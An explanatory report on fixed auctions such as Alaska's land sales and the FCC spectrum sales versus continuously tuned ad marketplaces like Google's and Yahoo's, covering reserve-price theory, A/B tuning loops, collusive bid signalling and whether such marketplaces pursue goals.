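# Fixed Auction Rules and Continuously Tuned Platform Marketplaces: Which Are Goal-Directed, and Whose Goals Do They Pursue?

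## What are fixed auctions, tuned marketplaces and goal-directed systems?

In a marketplace, people buy and sell under a common set of rules. The rules determine who may trade, how buyers and sellers arrive at a price, and what share, if any, goes to the operator, the company or public body that runs the marketplace and can change its rules. Some operators set the rules before trading starts and leave them alone until it ends. Others repeatedly change them, measure how each change affects a number such as revenue, and keep the changes that improve it. Search advertising, ride-hailing and online retail rely heavily on this constant adjustment. Because the changes follow measured results, such marketplaces can seem to pursue goals, as a person or a company does. Whether they do depends partly on how they run and partly on what it takes for anything to have a goal.

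Alaska's yearly sale of state land to its residents is a fixed auction by sealed bid. The Alaska Department of Natural Resources published the rules for the latest sale in *2026 Alaska State Land Offering* (2026), which lists 152 parcels, each with a minimum bid based on an appraisal. Residents could bid from June 10 to September 30, and during that period they could replace a bid but not withdraw it. The department refused bids by fax, email or telephone because they cannot arrive sealed. On October 21 officials opened the bids and sold each parcel to the highest valid bidder, with a limit of two parcels per person. According to Alaska News' *Alaskans won 81 pieces of state land* (2026), the sale brought in $3,280,531. The most expensive parcel, 40 acres with a minimum bid of $228,000, sold for $255,000.

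Google, too, sells the advertising space around its search results by auction. According to its guide for advertisers, an auction takes place every time someone searches, with different auctions for different places on the page. In *AI, personalization and the future of shopping* (2025), Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs the company's advertising and shopping business, put the number of searches at more than 5 trillion a year, or nearly 14 billion a day. Google also changes the settings of this auction while it runs, a practice that a US federal court examined in its 2024 ruling on the company's search business.

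Alaska's sale is a fixed auction, meaning that its rules and settings do not change in response to its own results while it runs. The department can still correct the terms after publication or cancel the sale, but bids stay sealed until opening day, so the amounts people offer cannot raise or lower a minimum bid while the sale is open. Google's auction is a tuned marketplace, meaning that its operator keeps changing its settings according to measured results.

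### Auctions, reserve prices and ranking rules

An auction uses bids to decide who gets a good and at what price. In the familiar English auction, the auctioneer calls out rising prices until only one bidder is left. The economist Leslie Fine, in *Auctions*, lists two main sealed-bid alternatives. The highest bidder wins in both, paying their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

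If three people bid $40,000, $31,000 and $25,000 for a cabin site, the highest bidder pays $40,000 under first-price rules and $31,000 under second-price rules. The rules also affect how people should bid. In a first-price auction, it makes sense to bid somewhat less than the site is worth to you, because you pay less if you still win. In a second-price auction, your bid affects whether you win but not the price you pay if you do, so bidding below your value gains nothing. Someone who values the site at $40,000 but bids $30,000 loses it to the rival who bid $31,000, when she could have had it for $9,000 less than it was worth to her. Bidding $50,000 instead of $40,000 changes the result only if a rival bids between those amounts, and then she overpays.

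A reserve price, which Alaska calls the minimum bid, is the lowest price at which the seller will sell. In a second-price auction it can also set the price. With a reserve of $35,000, the winner of the cabin site pays $35,000 instead of $31,000, because the second bid is below the reserve. With a reserve of $45,000, the site doesn't sell. A higher reserve therefore brings in more from some sales and prevents others, and the best level depends on what bidders are willing to pay, which the seller doesn't know beforehand. Alaska has an appraiser estimate the value. An operator that holds the same kind of auction millions of times can also try different reserves and compare the revenue.

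Many marketplaces must also rank advertisements on a page, products in search results, or drivers who could answer a passenger's request. The formula that does this is called a ranking rule. Google ranks advertisements by a score it calls Ad Rank. According to Google's *The ad auction*, the score combines the bid with the quality of the advertisement and of the page it leads to, minimum thresholds, the competitiveness of the auction, the context of the search, and the expected effect of additions such as a phone number. An advertiser with a lower bid can therefore rank above one with a higher bid.

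In a much simplified auction, two florists want the single place above the search results. Florist A offers $2 a click, and 2 in every 100 searchers would click on its advertisement. Florist B offers $1 a click, and 5 in every 100 would click. If the rule multiplies the bid by the number of clicks per 100 searches, A scores 4 and B scores 5, so B wins. Under the second-price idea, B pays just enough per click to match A's score, which is 80 cents (0.80 × 5 = 4). The operator then gives clicks less weight by multiplying the bid by the square root of the click figure instead. A now scores 2 × 1.41, or 2.83, and B scores 2.24, so A wins and pays about $1.58 a click, although neither the bids nor the searchers have changed. This report calls an adjustable quantity in the rules, such as the weight on clicks or a reserve price, a setting. Engineers would call it a parameter.

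A platform fee is the part of a payment that the operator keeps when somebody else is the seller. Alaska sells its own land and Google sells space on its own pages, so in their auctions the operator collects the whole price. A ride-hailing company that collects $25 from a passenger and passes $20 to the driver keeps a 20 per cent fee. If it raises the fee to 24 per cent and leaves the fare unchanged, the driver gets $19.

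### How an operator judges a change

The florists' operator can run an A/B test to find out whether it would do better with the square root. It assigns each search at random to the old rule or the new one, runs both at the same time and compares the results. With enough searches, the two groups are alike on average in everything except the rule, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the rule. Switching every search to the new rule on Monday and comparing that week with the one before would be less reliable, because demand for flowers changes from week to week and Valentine's Day would swamp any effect of the rule.

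The operator still has to choose its objective metric, the number by which it judges a change. The same test can support opposite decisions depending on that choice. In the florists' case, 1,000 searches produce 50 clicks at 80 cents under the old rule, or $40, and 20 clicks at about $1.58 under the square-root rule, or a little under $32. An operator whose metric is revenue per search keeps the old rule, while one whose metric is revenue per click adopts the new one.

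The operator runs a tuning loop when it repeatedly changes a setting, measures the result, and keeps or drops the change. People may make each decision, or software may make many of them.

### Adjustment within the rules and adjustment of the rules

A change in prices under a given set of rules is different from a change in the rules themselves. Prices in any auction respond to what people do, so confusing the two can make every marketplace look tuned.

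In the allocation of radio frequencies in the United States, the rules changed much more slowly than bids and prices did within an auction, so the two kinds of change are easy to tell apart. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), a popular account of that year's economics prize, describes how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, used to award licences after hearing companies argue for why they deserved them. Applications piled up, and the FCC moved to lotteries. These raised little money and left national phone companies with scattered licences, so in 1993 the government turned to auctions. Each step changed the rules in response to how the old ones had worked. In July 1994 the FCC held the first sale under a new design that offered all the licences at once and let companies bid repeatedly. It sold ten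 licences over 47 rounds for $617 million. Prices rose from round to round, and bidders could revise their offers in response to others' bids, but the rules had been written before the first round.

Prices can change on a schedule without anyone changing a rule. Alaska may offer the general public parcels that drew no bids, first at 30 per cent above appraised value, two weeks later at 15 per cent above, and two weeks after that at the appraised value. The department printed the dates and percentages in the brochure months earlier, so each price drop follows an existing rule. Results in Google's auction also often change while the formula stays the same. Advertisers can change their bids at any time, so the next search for pizza may show ads in a different order.

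For the 2026 round of its yearly oil and gas lease sales on the North Slope and in the Beaufort Sea, Alaska raised the minimum bid from $25 to $35 an acre, according to Alaska News' *State raises minimum bids to $35 an acre* (2026). This is a rule change, whatever the reason for it. It would be part of a tuning loop only if the state chose the new minimum based on what earlier sales brought in, then judged it by what the next sale brings in.

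Whether a marketplace counts as fixed or tuned therefore depends on the period one looks at. The land auction drew 452 bids in 2024, 350 in 2025 and 197 in 2026. If the department lowered its minimums next year to win bidders back, counted the bids and adjusted again, it would be running a very slow tuning loop, even though each auction's rules stayed fixed while it was open. It would also learn slowly, because one sale a year of parcels that differ in size, access and distance from a power line gives it little basis for concluding that a lower minimum changed the bidding. Google, by contrast, can split a single day's searches between two versions of a rule. Much of the practical difference between fixed and tuned marketplaces comes from the operator's ability to experiment on billions of small auctions and apply the results to later ones.

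### Goals, agents and aggregates

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour is organised to bring about some result and adjusts when circumstances change. A thermostat is the standard example. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, it turns on the heating, and if somebody opens a window, it keeps the heating on for longer. This kind of control, in which the gap between the present state and a target drives action that reduces the gap, is called negative feedback. Accounts of goal-directedness differ on what more a system needs, and some philosophers would deny that a thermostat has a goal.

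In the everyday sense, an agent has aims and a view of its situation, and uses that view to pursue its aims. A woman in Fairbanks who wants a cabin, thinks a certain parcel is worth $40,000 and sends in a bid is an agent. A group agent is an organised group that does the same as one body. The company Google is a good candidate because it has plans and forecasts, and its staff carry out decisions that no one of them made alone. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have set out conditions that a group must meet to count as an agent, though Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, discusses whether group agency is real or only a useful fiction.

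An aggregate is a collection of agents whose actions add up to a result that the collection itself does not aim at. For example, suppose a new hospital opens in a small town. Nurses look for flats, landlords get more enquiries and raise their rents, a retired couple lets out a spare room, and a builder from another town sees the higher rents and starts a new block of flats. The town ends up with more housing and higher rents. The nurses wanted somewhere to live and the builder wanted a profit, but no one planned either result.

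This is why philosophers and economists often use a market as their example of an aggregate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) counts the large-scale effects of many exchanges, such as a change in the general price level, as part of what a market is. It contrasts markets with corporations, which typically have an internal hierarchy. A firm's managers can tell people what to do, but nobody in the town instructed the builder, who may never have heard of the hospital. He learned all he needed to know from the rents. Defenders of markets have emphasized this since Adam Smith, whose "invisible hand" stands for the idea that people pursuing their own interests can produce good results overall with no central planner. Later writers added that prices carry information about what people want that a planner would struggle to collect.

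The picture fits best where there are many buyers and sellers, the goods are comparable and nobody knows much more than anybody else. The same encyclopedia entry notes that real markets contain pockets of unequal power, and that digital markets tend to become concentrated because a service often grows more useful as more people join it. A tuned marketplace fits the picture less well for another reason. Its many participants each want something different, but unlike the town with the hospital, it also has a company that watches the combined result, has a number by which to judge it, and can change the rules that produced it.

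The operator of a fixed auction can also have a purpose. In Alaska's land auction, the department describes making state land available to Alaskans as one of its key functions. Tuning adds a feedback loop, in which the results of trading change the terms of the next trade. Whether that loop makes a marketplace goal-directed is a separate question from whose goal it pursues. One can agree that a thermostat is directed at 20 degrees and still say that the householder chose that temperature. The goal of a marketplace could belong to more candidates: the company that owns it, the software that adjusts it, the people who trade there, and possibly the marketplace as a whole.

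## What aim does an auction have once its rules are fixed?

The rules of a fixed auction determine in advance the outcome of every possible set of bids. If such an auction has an aim, it must lie either in those rules or with the people who chose them. The second-price auction is a good example because its rules are short and economists have worked out which reserve price suits which aim.

### Why truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction

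In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey looked for a sealed-bid procedure that would work like an English auction, where the price stops rising at about the second-highest bidder's value because only one person still wants to bid. His solution was the second-price rule.

The cabin-site example showed why one bidder does best by bidding her true value. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any value and any set of rival bids. Bidding above or below her value changes the result only when the highest rival bid falls between her bid and her value, and then she either pays more than the item is worth to her or loses an item she could have bought for less. So no other bid can beat the truthful one, however her rivals bid and whatever she believes about them.

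Vickrey wanted the item to reach the person who values it most. He argued that a first-price auction can fail to do this when the bidders differ a lot or misjudge one another. His rule also spares people the work of guessing their rivals' plans, which he thought might attract more bidders. He noted that his proof assumes bidders do not collude, and that a dishonest seller could slip in a fake bid just below the top one. To prevent fake bids, he suggested that a trustworthy third party receive and certify the bids.

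### How a reserve price raises revenue

Suppose two people bid for an item under Vickrey's rule, and their values for it are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The seller gets nothing from keeping the item. Both people bid truthfully, so the price is the lower of the two values. The lower value exceeds x only if both values do, which has probability (1 − x)². Integrating this probability over x from 0 to 1 gives an average price of 1/3.

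Charging the winner her own bid would not bring in more. Vickrey worked out that in a first-price auction each of these two bidders would bid half her value. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the winning bid again averages 1/3. Roger Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved a general version of this for independent values and bidders who care only about their average gain. The seller's average revenue depends only on who gets the item in each situation and on how much a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain, whatever the payment formula. A reserve price does change average revenue, because it changes who gets the item, sometimes leaving it unsold.

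With a reserve of r, three things can happen.

| Bidders' values | Probability | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both below r | r² | 0 |
| One below r and one above | 2r(1 − r) | r |
| Both above r | (1 − r)² | r + (1 − r)/3 |

When only one bidder clears the reserve, she pays the reserve. When both do, their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between r and 1, and the lower one is on average a third of the way up that range. Multiplying each probability by its revenue and adding the results gives

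2r²(1 − r) + (1 − r)²(1 + 2r)/3 = 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³

The next table applies the formula to five reserve prices. Its last column shows the two bidders' combined average gain, meaning the winner's value minus the price.

| Reserve | Chance of a sale | Average revenue | Bidders' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 0.375 | 0.281 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.417 | 0.167 |
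| 0.75 | 44% | 0.333 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Revenue peaks at a reserve of 0.5. If the seller raises the reserve from r by a tiny amount e, they gain e whenever exactly one value is above the reserve, which has probability 2r(1 − r). But they lose a sale at price r whenever one value falls between r and r + e and the other is below r, which has probability 2re. The gain, 2r(1 − r)e, equals the loss, 2r²e, when r is 0.5. Below 0.5, raising the reserve increases revenue, and above 0.5 it reduces revenue.

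Extra bidders multiply both sides of this comparison by the same factor, so the best reserve stays at 0.5 however many people bid. In Myerson's example, values run from 0 to 100 and the best reserve is 50. The chance that no bidder's value reaches the reserve is one half with one bidder and less than one in a thousand with ten, so the reserve matters most when there are few bidders. With one bidder and no reserve, the seller would get nothing, since any positive bid would win, while a reserve of 50 brings in 25 on average.

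With two bidders, raising the reserve price from 0 to 0.5 increases the seller's revenue by 0.083 on average and reduces the bidders' gains by twice that. The other half of the bidders' loss benefits nobody, because in a quarter of cases the item stays with a seller who has no use for it, even though a bidder wanted it.

### Where the seller's aim comes in

A charity that wants a donated piano to go to whoever will value it most would set no reserve. A dealer with the same piano and the same two bidders would set a reserve of 0.5 to make money. Their different aims change only the reserve. In both auctions, the auctioneer discards any bid below the reserve, picks the highest of the rest, and charges the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is larger.

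You can't always work back from the number to the aim. Suppose a school owns the piano, gets 0.5 worth of use out of it and would give it up only to somebody who values it more. The school also sets a reserve of 0.5, and its auction is the same as the dealer's in every detail. (If the school wanted to make as much money as possible, Myerson's formula would put its reserve at 0.75.)

None of the auctioneer's steps uses revenue as an input. A thousand pianos sold this way will bring in about 417 with a reserve of 0.5, but about 171 with a badly chosen reserve of 0.9. Even with the bad reserve, the thousandth sale will follow the same steps as the first. To correct the reserve, somebody would have to add up the receipts, estimate what another reserve might have earned, and change r.

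The seller's estimate of what people will pay can also be wrong from the start. Myerson pointed out that bidding truthfully is still best for the bidders, because the payment rule doesn't depend on the seller's beliefs about their values. A seller who overestimates what people will pay for a piano would therefore receive honest bids and repeatedly refuse them. Myerson advised choosing the design using the best available estimate, and warned that a bad estimate leads to a bad design.

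In *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) modeled a seller who runs many auctions in a row and announces at the start how the history of bids, sales and payments will determine each new reserve. They defined the auction as static if the reserve doesn't depend on that history. They proved that a seller who already knows how bidders' values are distributed can do no better than a constant reserve, provided that the distribution meets a technical condition, which the one in the piano example does. Earlier bids become useful when the seller is unsure about the distribution, which is why some platforms look for the best reserve by repeated testing. So a fixed auction can be the best choice even for a seller who cares only about money, and keeping the rules fixed doesn't show that the operator lacks a goal.

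### How the United States revised its spectrum auctions

Real auctions often have several aims. In section 309(j) of the Communications Act, Congress authorised the FCC to auction radio licences and told it to pursue rapid deployment of new services, licences for small businesses as well as large ones, efficient use of the spectrum, and recovery of part of the spectrum's value for the public. Congress went further on revenue in 1997, when, according to the FCC's *Comment Sought on Reserve Prices or Minimum Opening Bids* (1998), the Balanced Budget Act called for a reserve price or a minimum opening bid unless the agency decided that this was not in the public interest.

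One sale shows how far an auction's results can depart from such aims even when everyone follows the bidding procedure. Between August 1996 and January 1997 the FCC sold 1,479 licences, three (known as D, E and F) in each of 493 local markets. It reserved the F licences for smaller companies and gave those companies discounts. As in the 1994 sale, all the licences were open for bidding at once, and bidding continued until a round passed with no new bid on any of them. Bidders could enter any whole-dollar amount above the minimum, and after each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name.

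*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some bidders used this freedom to send messages. US West and McLeod both wanted the licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which the FCC had numbered market 378. In round 59 US West bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had led since round 24 with a bid of $287,000. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that the bid was a response to its bidding for Rochester. It retook Waterloo by bidding $58,000 more than its earlier $287,000, and bid for Rochester again in round 62. Two rounds later US West bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another of McLeod's markets in Iowa, and $1,059,000 for Rochester. McLeod took back Marshalltown and gave up Rochester.

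Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Justice Department on the case, searched all 23,157 bids for this pattern and for similar retaliation without the coded digits. They found 37 episodes, and the retaliating bidder got the licence it wanted in 19 of them. Six of the 153 registered bidders regularly used these tactics, and those six won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by population covered. They paid about $2.50 per person covered for D and E licences, while the others paid $4.34.

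The cost to the public is much less clear. Cramton and Schwartz first estimated how much more the licences won through signalling would otherwise have sold for, and put the loss at $12 million to $18 million in a sale that raised over $2 billion. They thought this figure was too low, because a successful threat leaves no bidding war in the data and can hold down prices in many other markets. When they compared licences in similar markets, the six bidders still paid about 36 per cent less for D and E licences. That comparison can't rule out that the six were better at finding bargains, and the two economists called their evidence of signalling circumstantial. Even this analysis took specialists with the full record of bids. The auction software did no such analysis and accepted $313,378 as a valid bid.

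On November 26, 1996, while the auction was still running, High Plains Wireless filed an emergency motion asking the FCC to disqualify a rival bidder, Mercury PCS II. Cramton and Schwartz list Mercury as having used coded bids on Amarillo to drive High Plains out of the bidding for Lubbock, Texas. They report that the FCC and the Justice Department saw coded bids during the auction. But the auction continued under the same rules until it ended two months later.

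High Plains then petitioned the FCC on March 21, 1997 to deny all 32 of Mercury's licence applications, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1997). The agency's wireless bureau granted 23 of the licences, subject to the outcome of the investigations, and held back the other nine. On October 28, 1997 the commission itself proposed a $650,000 penalty, and its *Mercury PCS II, LLC* found the company "apparently liable" under the agency's rule against collusion. *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*, in the trade paper RCR Wireless, reported Mercury's answer that the numbers were mere "gamesmanship". RCR Wireless also reported a filing in which Mercury told the agency that bidders had used trailing numbers in the A, B and C licence sales too, and that no rule forbade them. The FCC had sold the A and B licences together, so if Mercury was right, the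 practice had gone through two earlier auctions before a losing bidder's complaint led the FCC to act.

The Justice Department sued Mercury, Omnipoint, and 21st Century Bidding on November 10, 1998, after all three had agreed to settle. According to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings*, the settlements assigned no guilt or penalty and only required the companies to promise not to use trailing numbers again. The Justice Department's *U.S. v. Mercury PCS II, L.L.C.* page dates the final judgment in Mercury's case to April 29, 1999, almost two and a half years after High Plains' motion.

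By then the promise was redundant, because the FCC had already changed the software to stop bidders from choosing the digits of their bids. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) traces the change to the agency's sixteenth auction. Bidders now picked an amount from a short menu instead of typing one. In two later sales, the menu had nine entries. The smallest was the minimum acceptable bid, and the largest was typically 80 to 90 per cent above the standing bid. From the sixteenth auction on, the FCC also limited how often bidders could withdraw bids, which some had done in combination with retaliation.

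Cramton and Schwartz expected retaliation to continue without the digits, and it seems to have. In the FCC's 2006 sale, Cavalier Wireless bid on a Hawaii licence that T-Mobile had led for about 60 rounds. T-Mobile immediately bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading and T-Mobile had never bid. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again. The FCC had considered hiding bidders' names in that sale, but had announced beforehand that it would publish them if there was enough competition, meaning that the bidders' combined entitlement to bid was at least three times the licences on offer. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public.

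In the 2008 sale, which raised about $19 billion, the FCC published only the highest bid on each licence and withheld bidders' names until the end. Before the sale, Verizon and Google supported the change, while MetroPCS said it would hurt small firms. Peter Cramton, who had helped to document the coded bids, wrote on behalf of AT&T that anonymity would reduce efficiency.

Bajari and Yeo compared four FCC auctions from 1995 to 2008 and concluded that the rule changes limited tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an explicit agreement. Their evidence is suggestive at best because, as they acknowledged, the licences and the mobile phone industry changed along with the rules. The FCC also could not run the same sale twice under different rules.

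### Does the auction itself have a purpose?

An auction can be described as having a purpose that its designers gave it, as a clock does, without pursuing that purpose itself. This explains the design. Bidders choose from a menu of bids because free choice of digits let them send messages, and the dealer's reserve is 0.5 because no other reserve earns more. It also explains why the 1996 sale can be said to have gone wrong even though the software handled every bid as programmed, since the sale had a purpose and served it badly.

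But an auction's purpose seems able to change while the auction stays the same. If the charity sold its piano to the dealer, and the dealer was too lazy to set a reserve, the auction would work exactly as before but be run for profit. Vickrey proposed the second-price rule so that goods would go to those who value them most. Until recently, according to Nedelec and colleagues, most of the biggest online platforms used it to sell advertising space, and their interest was revenue. It is hard to identify a single purpose for the spectrum sales, since Congress listed several and left the FCC to balance them.

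Another view is that only an auction's designers have aims, and the auction itself has none. This fits the record, in which High Plains wanted Lubbock and complained, FCC staff redesigned the bidding screen, and Justice Department lawyers went to court, while the software kept accepting bids. But this view doesn't easily account for designs that outlast their designers. If everyone who chose a reserve price had left the company, the revenue they expected from it would still explain the price, and a newcomer could still discover that it was too high to bring in that revenue.

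The two descriptions imply the same auction behaviour, but differ on whether a thing can have a purpose when its part in achieving it is entirely passive. We ordinarily say that clocks and can openers have purposes, and there is little reason not to say the same of auctions. Having a purpose in this sense still falls well short of being goal-directed, which requires behaviour that adjusts when circumstances change. If a bid is below the reserve price, for example, the auctioneer refuses it, and nothing further happens to close the gap.

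An ascending auction is a harder case. Only the bidders push the price up, but because it climbs until the competition runs out, the auction itself can seem to seek the highest price. Cramton and Schwartz give an example with two identical items and two bidders who each want both. As the price rises from zero, a bidder can reduce the number she wants but can't increase it again. Under the example's assumptions, each bidder immediately settles for one item, because that is better than driving up the price of two. The auction then ends at a price of zero, having followed its rules exactly.

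The FCC's sales were not perfectly fixed either. During the 1996 auction, staff decided to simplify the minimum raise to 10 per cent from round 127 onward. In these auctions they could also increase the share of its entitlement that each company had to keep using, which Bajari and Yeo explain as a way to keep the auction moving. So people were watching the pace of bidding and adjusting the sale as it ran. Taken together, the agency and its sequence of auctions do look self-correcting, since a sale that goes badly is followed by a later one with different rules. But the correction depends on people who can compare a result with what they wanted, and they took nearly twelve years to get from the coded bids of 1996 to hiding bidders' names in 2008.

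## How does a platform tune its marketplace?

A platform that doesn't know how its bidders' values are distributed can still find a good reserve price by testing. For example, in an auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best reserve is 0.5, so we can check the result of testing against it.

### One setting, step by step

Suppose a platform runs the two-bidder auction thousands of times a day with no reserve price. It first chooses a setting and a change to try, here a reserve of 0.1. It then randomly assigns half of the auctions to the old rule and half to the new one, and measures average revenue per auction in both groups. The new reserve earns 0.342 against 0.333, so the platform keeps it and applies it to every auction. Then it repeats the cycle, testing 0.2 against 0.1.

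| Reserve tried | Average revenue | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | starting point |
| 0.1 | 0.342 | keep |
| 0.2 | 0.363 | keep |
| 0.3 | 0.387 | keep |
| 0.4 | 0.408 | keep |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | keep |
| 0.6 | 0.405 | drop, go back to 0.5 |

The loop stops at 0.5, the reserve that Myerson's formula gives, although nobody has estimated how much bidders are willing to pay. If bidders' values later spread out to between 0 and 1.2, the platform would move the reserve to 0.6 if it were still testing, and otherwise leave it at 0.5.

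The table lists long-run averages, which a real test can only estimate. Revenue from a single auction varies between 0 and nearly 1, while the average revenue at reserves of 0.4 and 0.5 differs by less than 0.009. With 100 auctions in each group, the worse of these two reserves would show higher revenue in about four out of ten tests, compared with about one in 200 tests with 10,000 auctions in each group.

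The size of the step matters too, because the revenue curve is flat at a reserve of 0 as well as at the best reserve. Going from 0 to 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to average revenue, and the platform would need roughly 75 million auctions in each group to detect that gain as reliably. An operator who tried only tiny steps would probably conclude that reserve prices don't affect revenue.

People normally choose which setting to tune, which changes to try and which metric to use as the objective, and they decide how much evidence is enough. Software assigns auctions to groups, records the results and computes the averages. Either people or software can decide whether to adopt a change. Companies often combine testing and adoption by giving a new version more and more of their traffic while watching for trouble. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes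 these "ramp-up" experiments as standard practice.

### Handing the decisions to software

Software can also choose each new reserve. *Reserve Price Optimization for First Price Auctions* (Feng, Lahaie and colleagues, 2020) sets out an algorithm for ad exchanges, where websites auction advertising space in real time. In each round, the software raises the current reserve by, say, 10 per cent in some randomly chosen auctions and lowers it by 10 per cent in others. It divides the difference in average revenue by the difference in reserve to get the slope of the revenue curve, then moves the reserve in the direction that increases revenue, by more if the slope is steep.

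In the two-bidder example, a platform starting with a reserve of 0.3 would test 0.27 and 0.33. These earn about 0.380 and 0.394, so the slope of revenue is about 0.24. If the software moves the reserve by half the slope, the next reserve is 0.42, followed by 0.49 and 0.50.

Feng and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed the method for first-price auctions, where the problem is harder because a higher reserve brings in more only if it leads somebody to bid more. They assumed that each bidder sees the reserve before bidding and responds to it in a fixed way. Bids far above the reserve should then hardly respond, so the software can treat most of their variation as noise and find the slope from fewer auctions. The researchers tested this on invented bidders and on bids from the logs of Google's ad exchange, but they had to simulate how the bidders would respond. The results are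 therefore evidence that the method finds a peak quickly, but not that it would raise revenue by any particular amount on a live exchange. The software may also stop at a low peak if the revenue curve has several, though the researchers found that many curves in practice have only one.

With such an algorithm, people still choose the starting reserve, the size of the test changes, the number of auctions per round and revenue as the metric. After that, nobody needs to approve individual reserves.

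### Yahoo's reserve-price experiment

Yahoo's 2008 experiment relied on people for more of the decisions. Advertisers bid for a keyword such as "Hawaii", and Yahoo showed their links to people who searched for it. Links higher on the page attracted more clicks, and each advertiser paid roughly the bid of the advertiser below. The minimum bid was 10 cents a click. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2009), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, report that Yahoo had reached this figure by experiment, without guidance from auction theory, raising the minimum from 1 cent in 1998 to 5 cents in 2001 and 10 cents in 2003.

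Reserve prices can matter more in these auctions than in the sale of a single item. Ostrovsky and Schwarz give an example with two advertisers and two positions, where the lower position gets 0.7 clicks for every click on the upper one. Without a reserve, either advertiser can get the lower position for free, so they compete only for the upper position's extra 0.3 clicks, and average revenue is 0.1. A reserve of 0.5 raises average revenue to 0.475.

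Yahoo's staff chose 461,648 keywords that had enough searches and bidders to study, and collected several weeks of bids. For each keyword, software estimated the distribution of bidders' values that best reproduced the number of bidders, the average bid and the spread of bids, then calculated the best reserve price. The median calculated reserve was 20 cents, and a tenth were 72 cents or more. The company moved most reserves 40, 50 or 60 per cent of the way from 10 cents to the calculated level, choosing the percentage for each keyword at random. It applied the new reserves to 438,632 keywords and left 23,016 at 10 cents. The second group was small partly because a pilot had suggested that the new reserves would increase revenue, so withholding them would be expensive.

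Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared 30 days in May and June with 30 days in August. With the new reserves, pages showed almost one fewer advertisement on average. Revenue per keyword rose by nearly 13 per cent relative to the control group, but leaving out a single keyword from that group cut the gain to about 8 per cent. Much of the noise came from seasonal changes in searches, which rose sharply for the Beijing Olympics over the summer and fell sharply for the basketball play-offs. When they held each keyword's number of searches at its earlier level, the estimated gain was 2.7 per cent and far more certain.

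| Keywords | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|
| All | +2.7% |
| At least 10 searches a day | +3.3% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | −2.2% |
| Calculated reserve of 20 cents or more | +3.8% |
| Calculated reserve under 20 cents | −9.2% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | about +10% |
| 5.5 advertisers or more | about +2.5% |

The bigger gain where there were few advertisers fits the theory. The 9.2 per cent loss came from keywords where the calculated reserve was close to the old one. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that Yahoo's discounts for popular advertisements partly caused this loss, because they could push some advertisers' reserves below the old 10 cents. These keywords brought in 7 per cent of revenue, so an operator looking only at the overall figure would keep the change and miss the loss.

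They found no systematic difference between moving reserves 40, 50 or 60 per cent of the way to the optimum. The revenue curve is flat near its peak, so a reserve close to the optimum earns almost as much as the optimum itself. Setting it too low is safer than setting it too high. In the two-bidder example, a reserve of 0.4 earns slightly more than one of 0.6.

The revenue gained from a reserve price also depends on what the reserve replaces. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a field experiment at a large publisher in which reserves raised revenue by 35 per cent compared with no reserve. Yahoo's 2.7 per cent gain was over a minimum price that the company had already been adjusting for years.

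### How bidders can respond

Yahoo's calculation did not account for the fact that advertisers might change their bids once they knew the company used those bids to set later reserves. Ostrovsky and Schwarz expected this effect to be small with enough bidders. Yahoo could have avoided it by basing each advertiser's reserve only on the others' bids, but it wanted everyone bidding on a keyword to face the same reserve, apart from the adjustment for quality.

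The case for truthful bidding in a second-price auction assumes that a bid has no effect on later auctions. Suppose a woman is the only bidder in ten auctions in a row and values each item at 0.8. The reserve starts at 0.3, and after each auction the seller resets it to her last bid. If she bids 0.8, she gains 0.5 in the first auction and nothing in the other nine. If she bids below her value, which economists call bid shading, and offers 0.3 every time, she gains 0.5 in each auction.

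A bidder can bring a reserve down by bidding high as well as by bidding low. *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions* (Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet, 2019) studies a bidder who knows that the seller will pick whichever reserve earns the most against her pattern of bids. Take a lone bidder whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. If she bids truthfully, the seller sets a reserve of 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average, and her average gain is 0.125. Under the paper's formula, she instead bids 0.25/(1 − v) whenever her value v is below 0.5, and bids truthfully above that. She then never bids below 0.25 and often bids more than the item is worth to her.

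A seller studying these bids finds that every reserve from 0.25 to 0.5 earns the same 0.25. If the seller sets the reserve at 0.25, the bidder wins every time and her average gain doubles to 0.25. She overpays when she values the item at less than 0.25, but her gains at higher values outweigh those losses. This strategy relies on the seller choosing the lowest of several equally good reserves, though the researchers note that a tiny extra incentive would be enough to ensure that choice.

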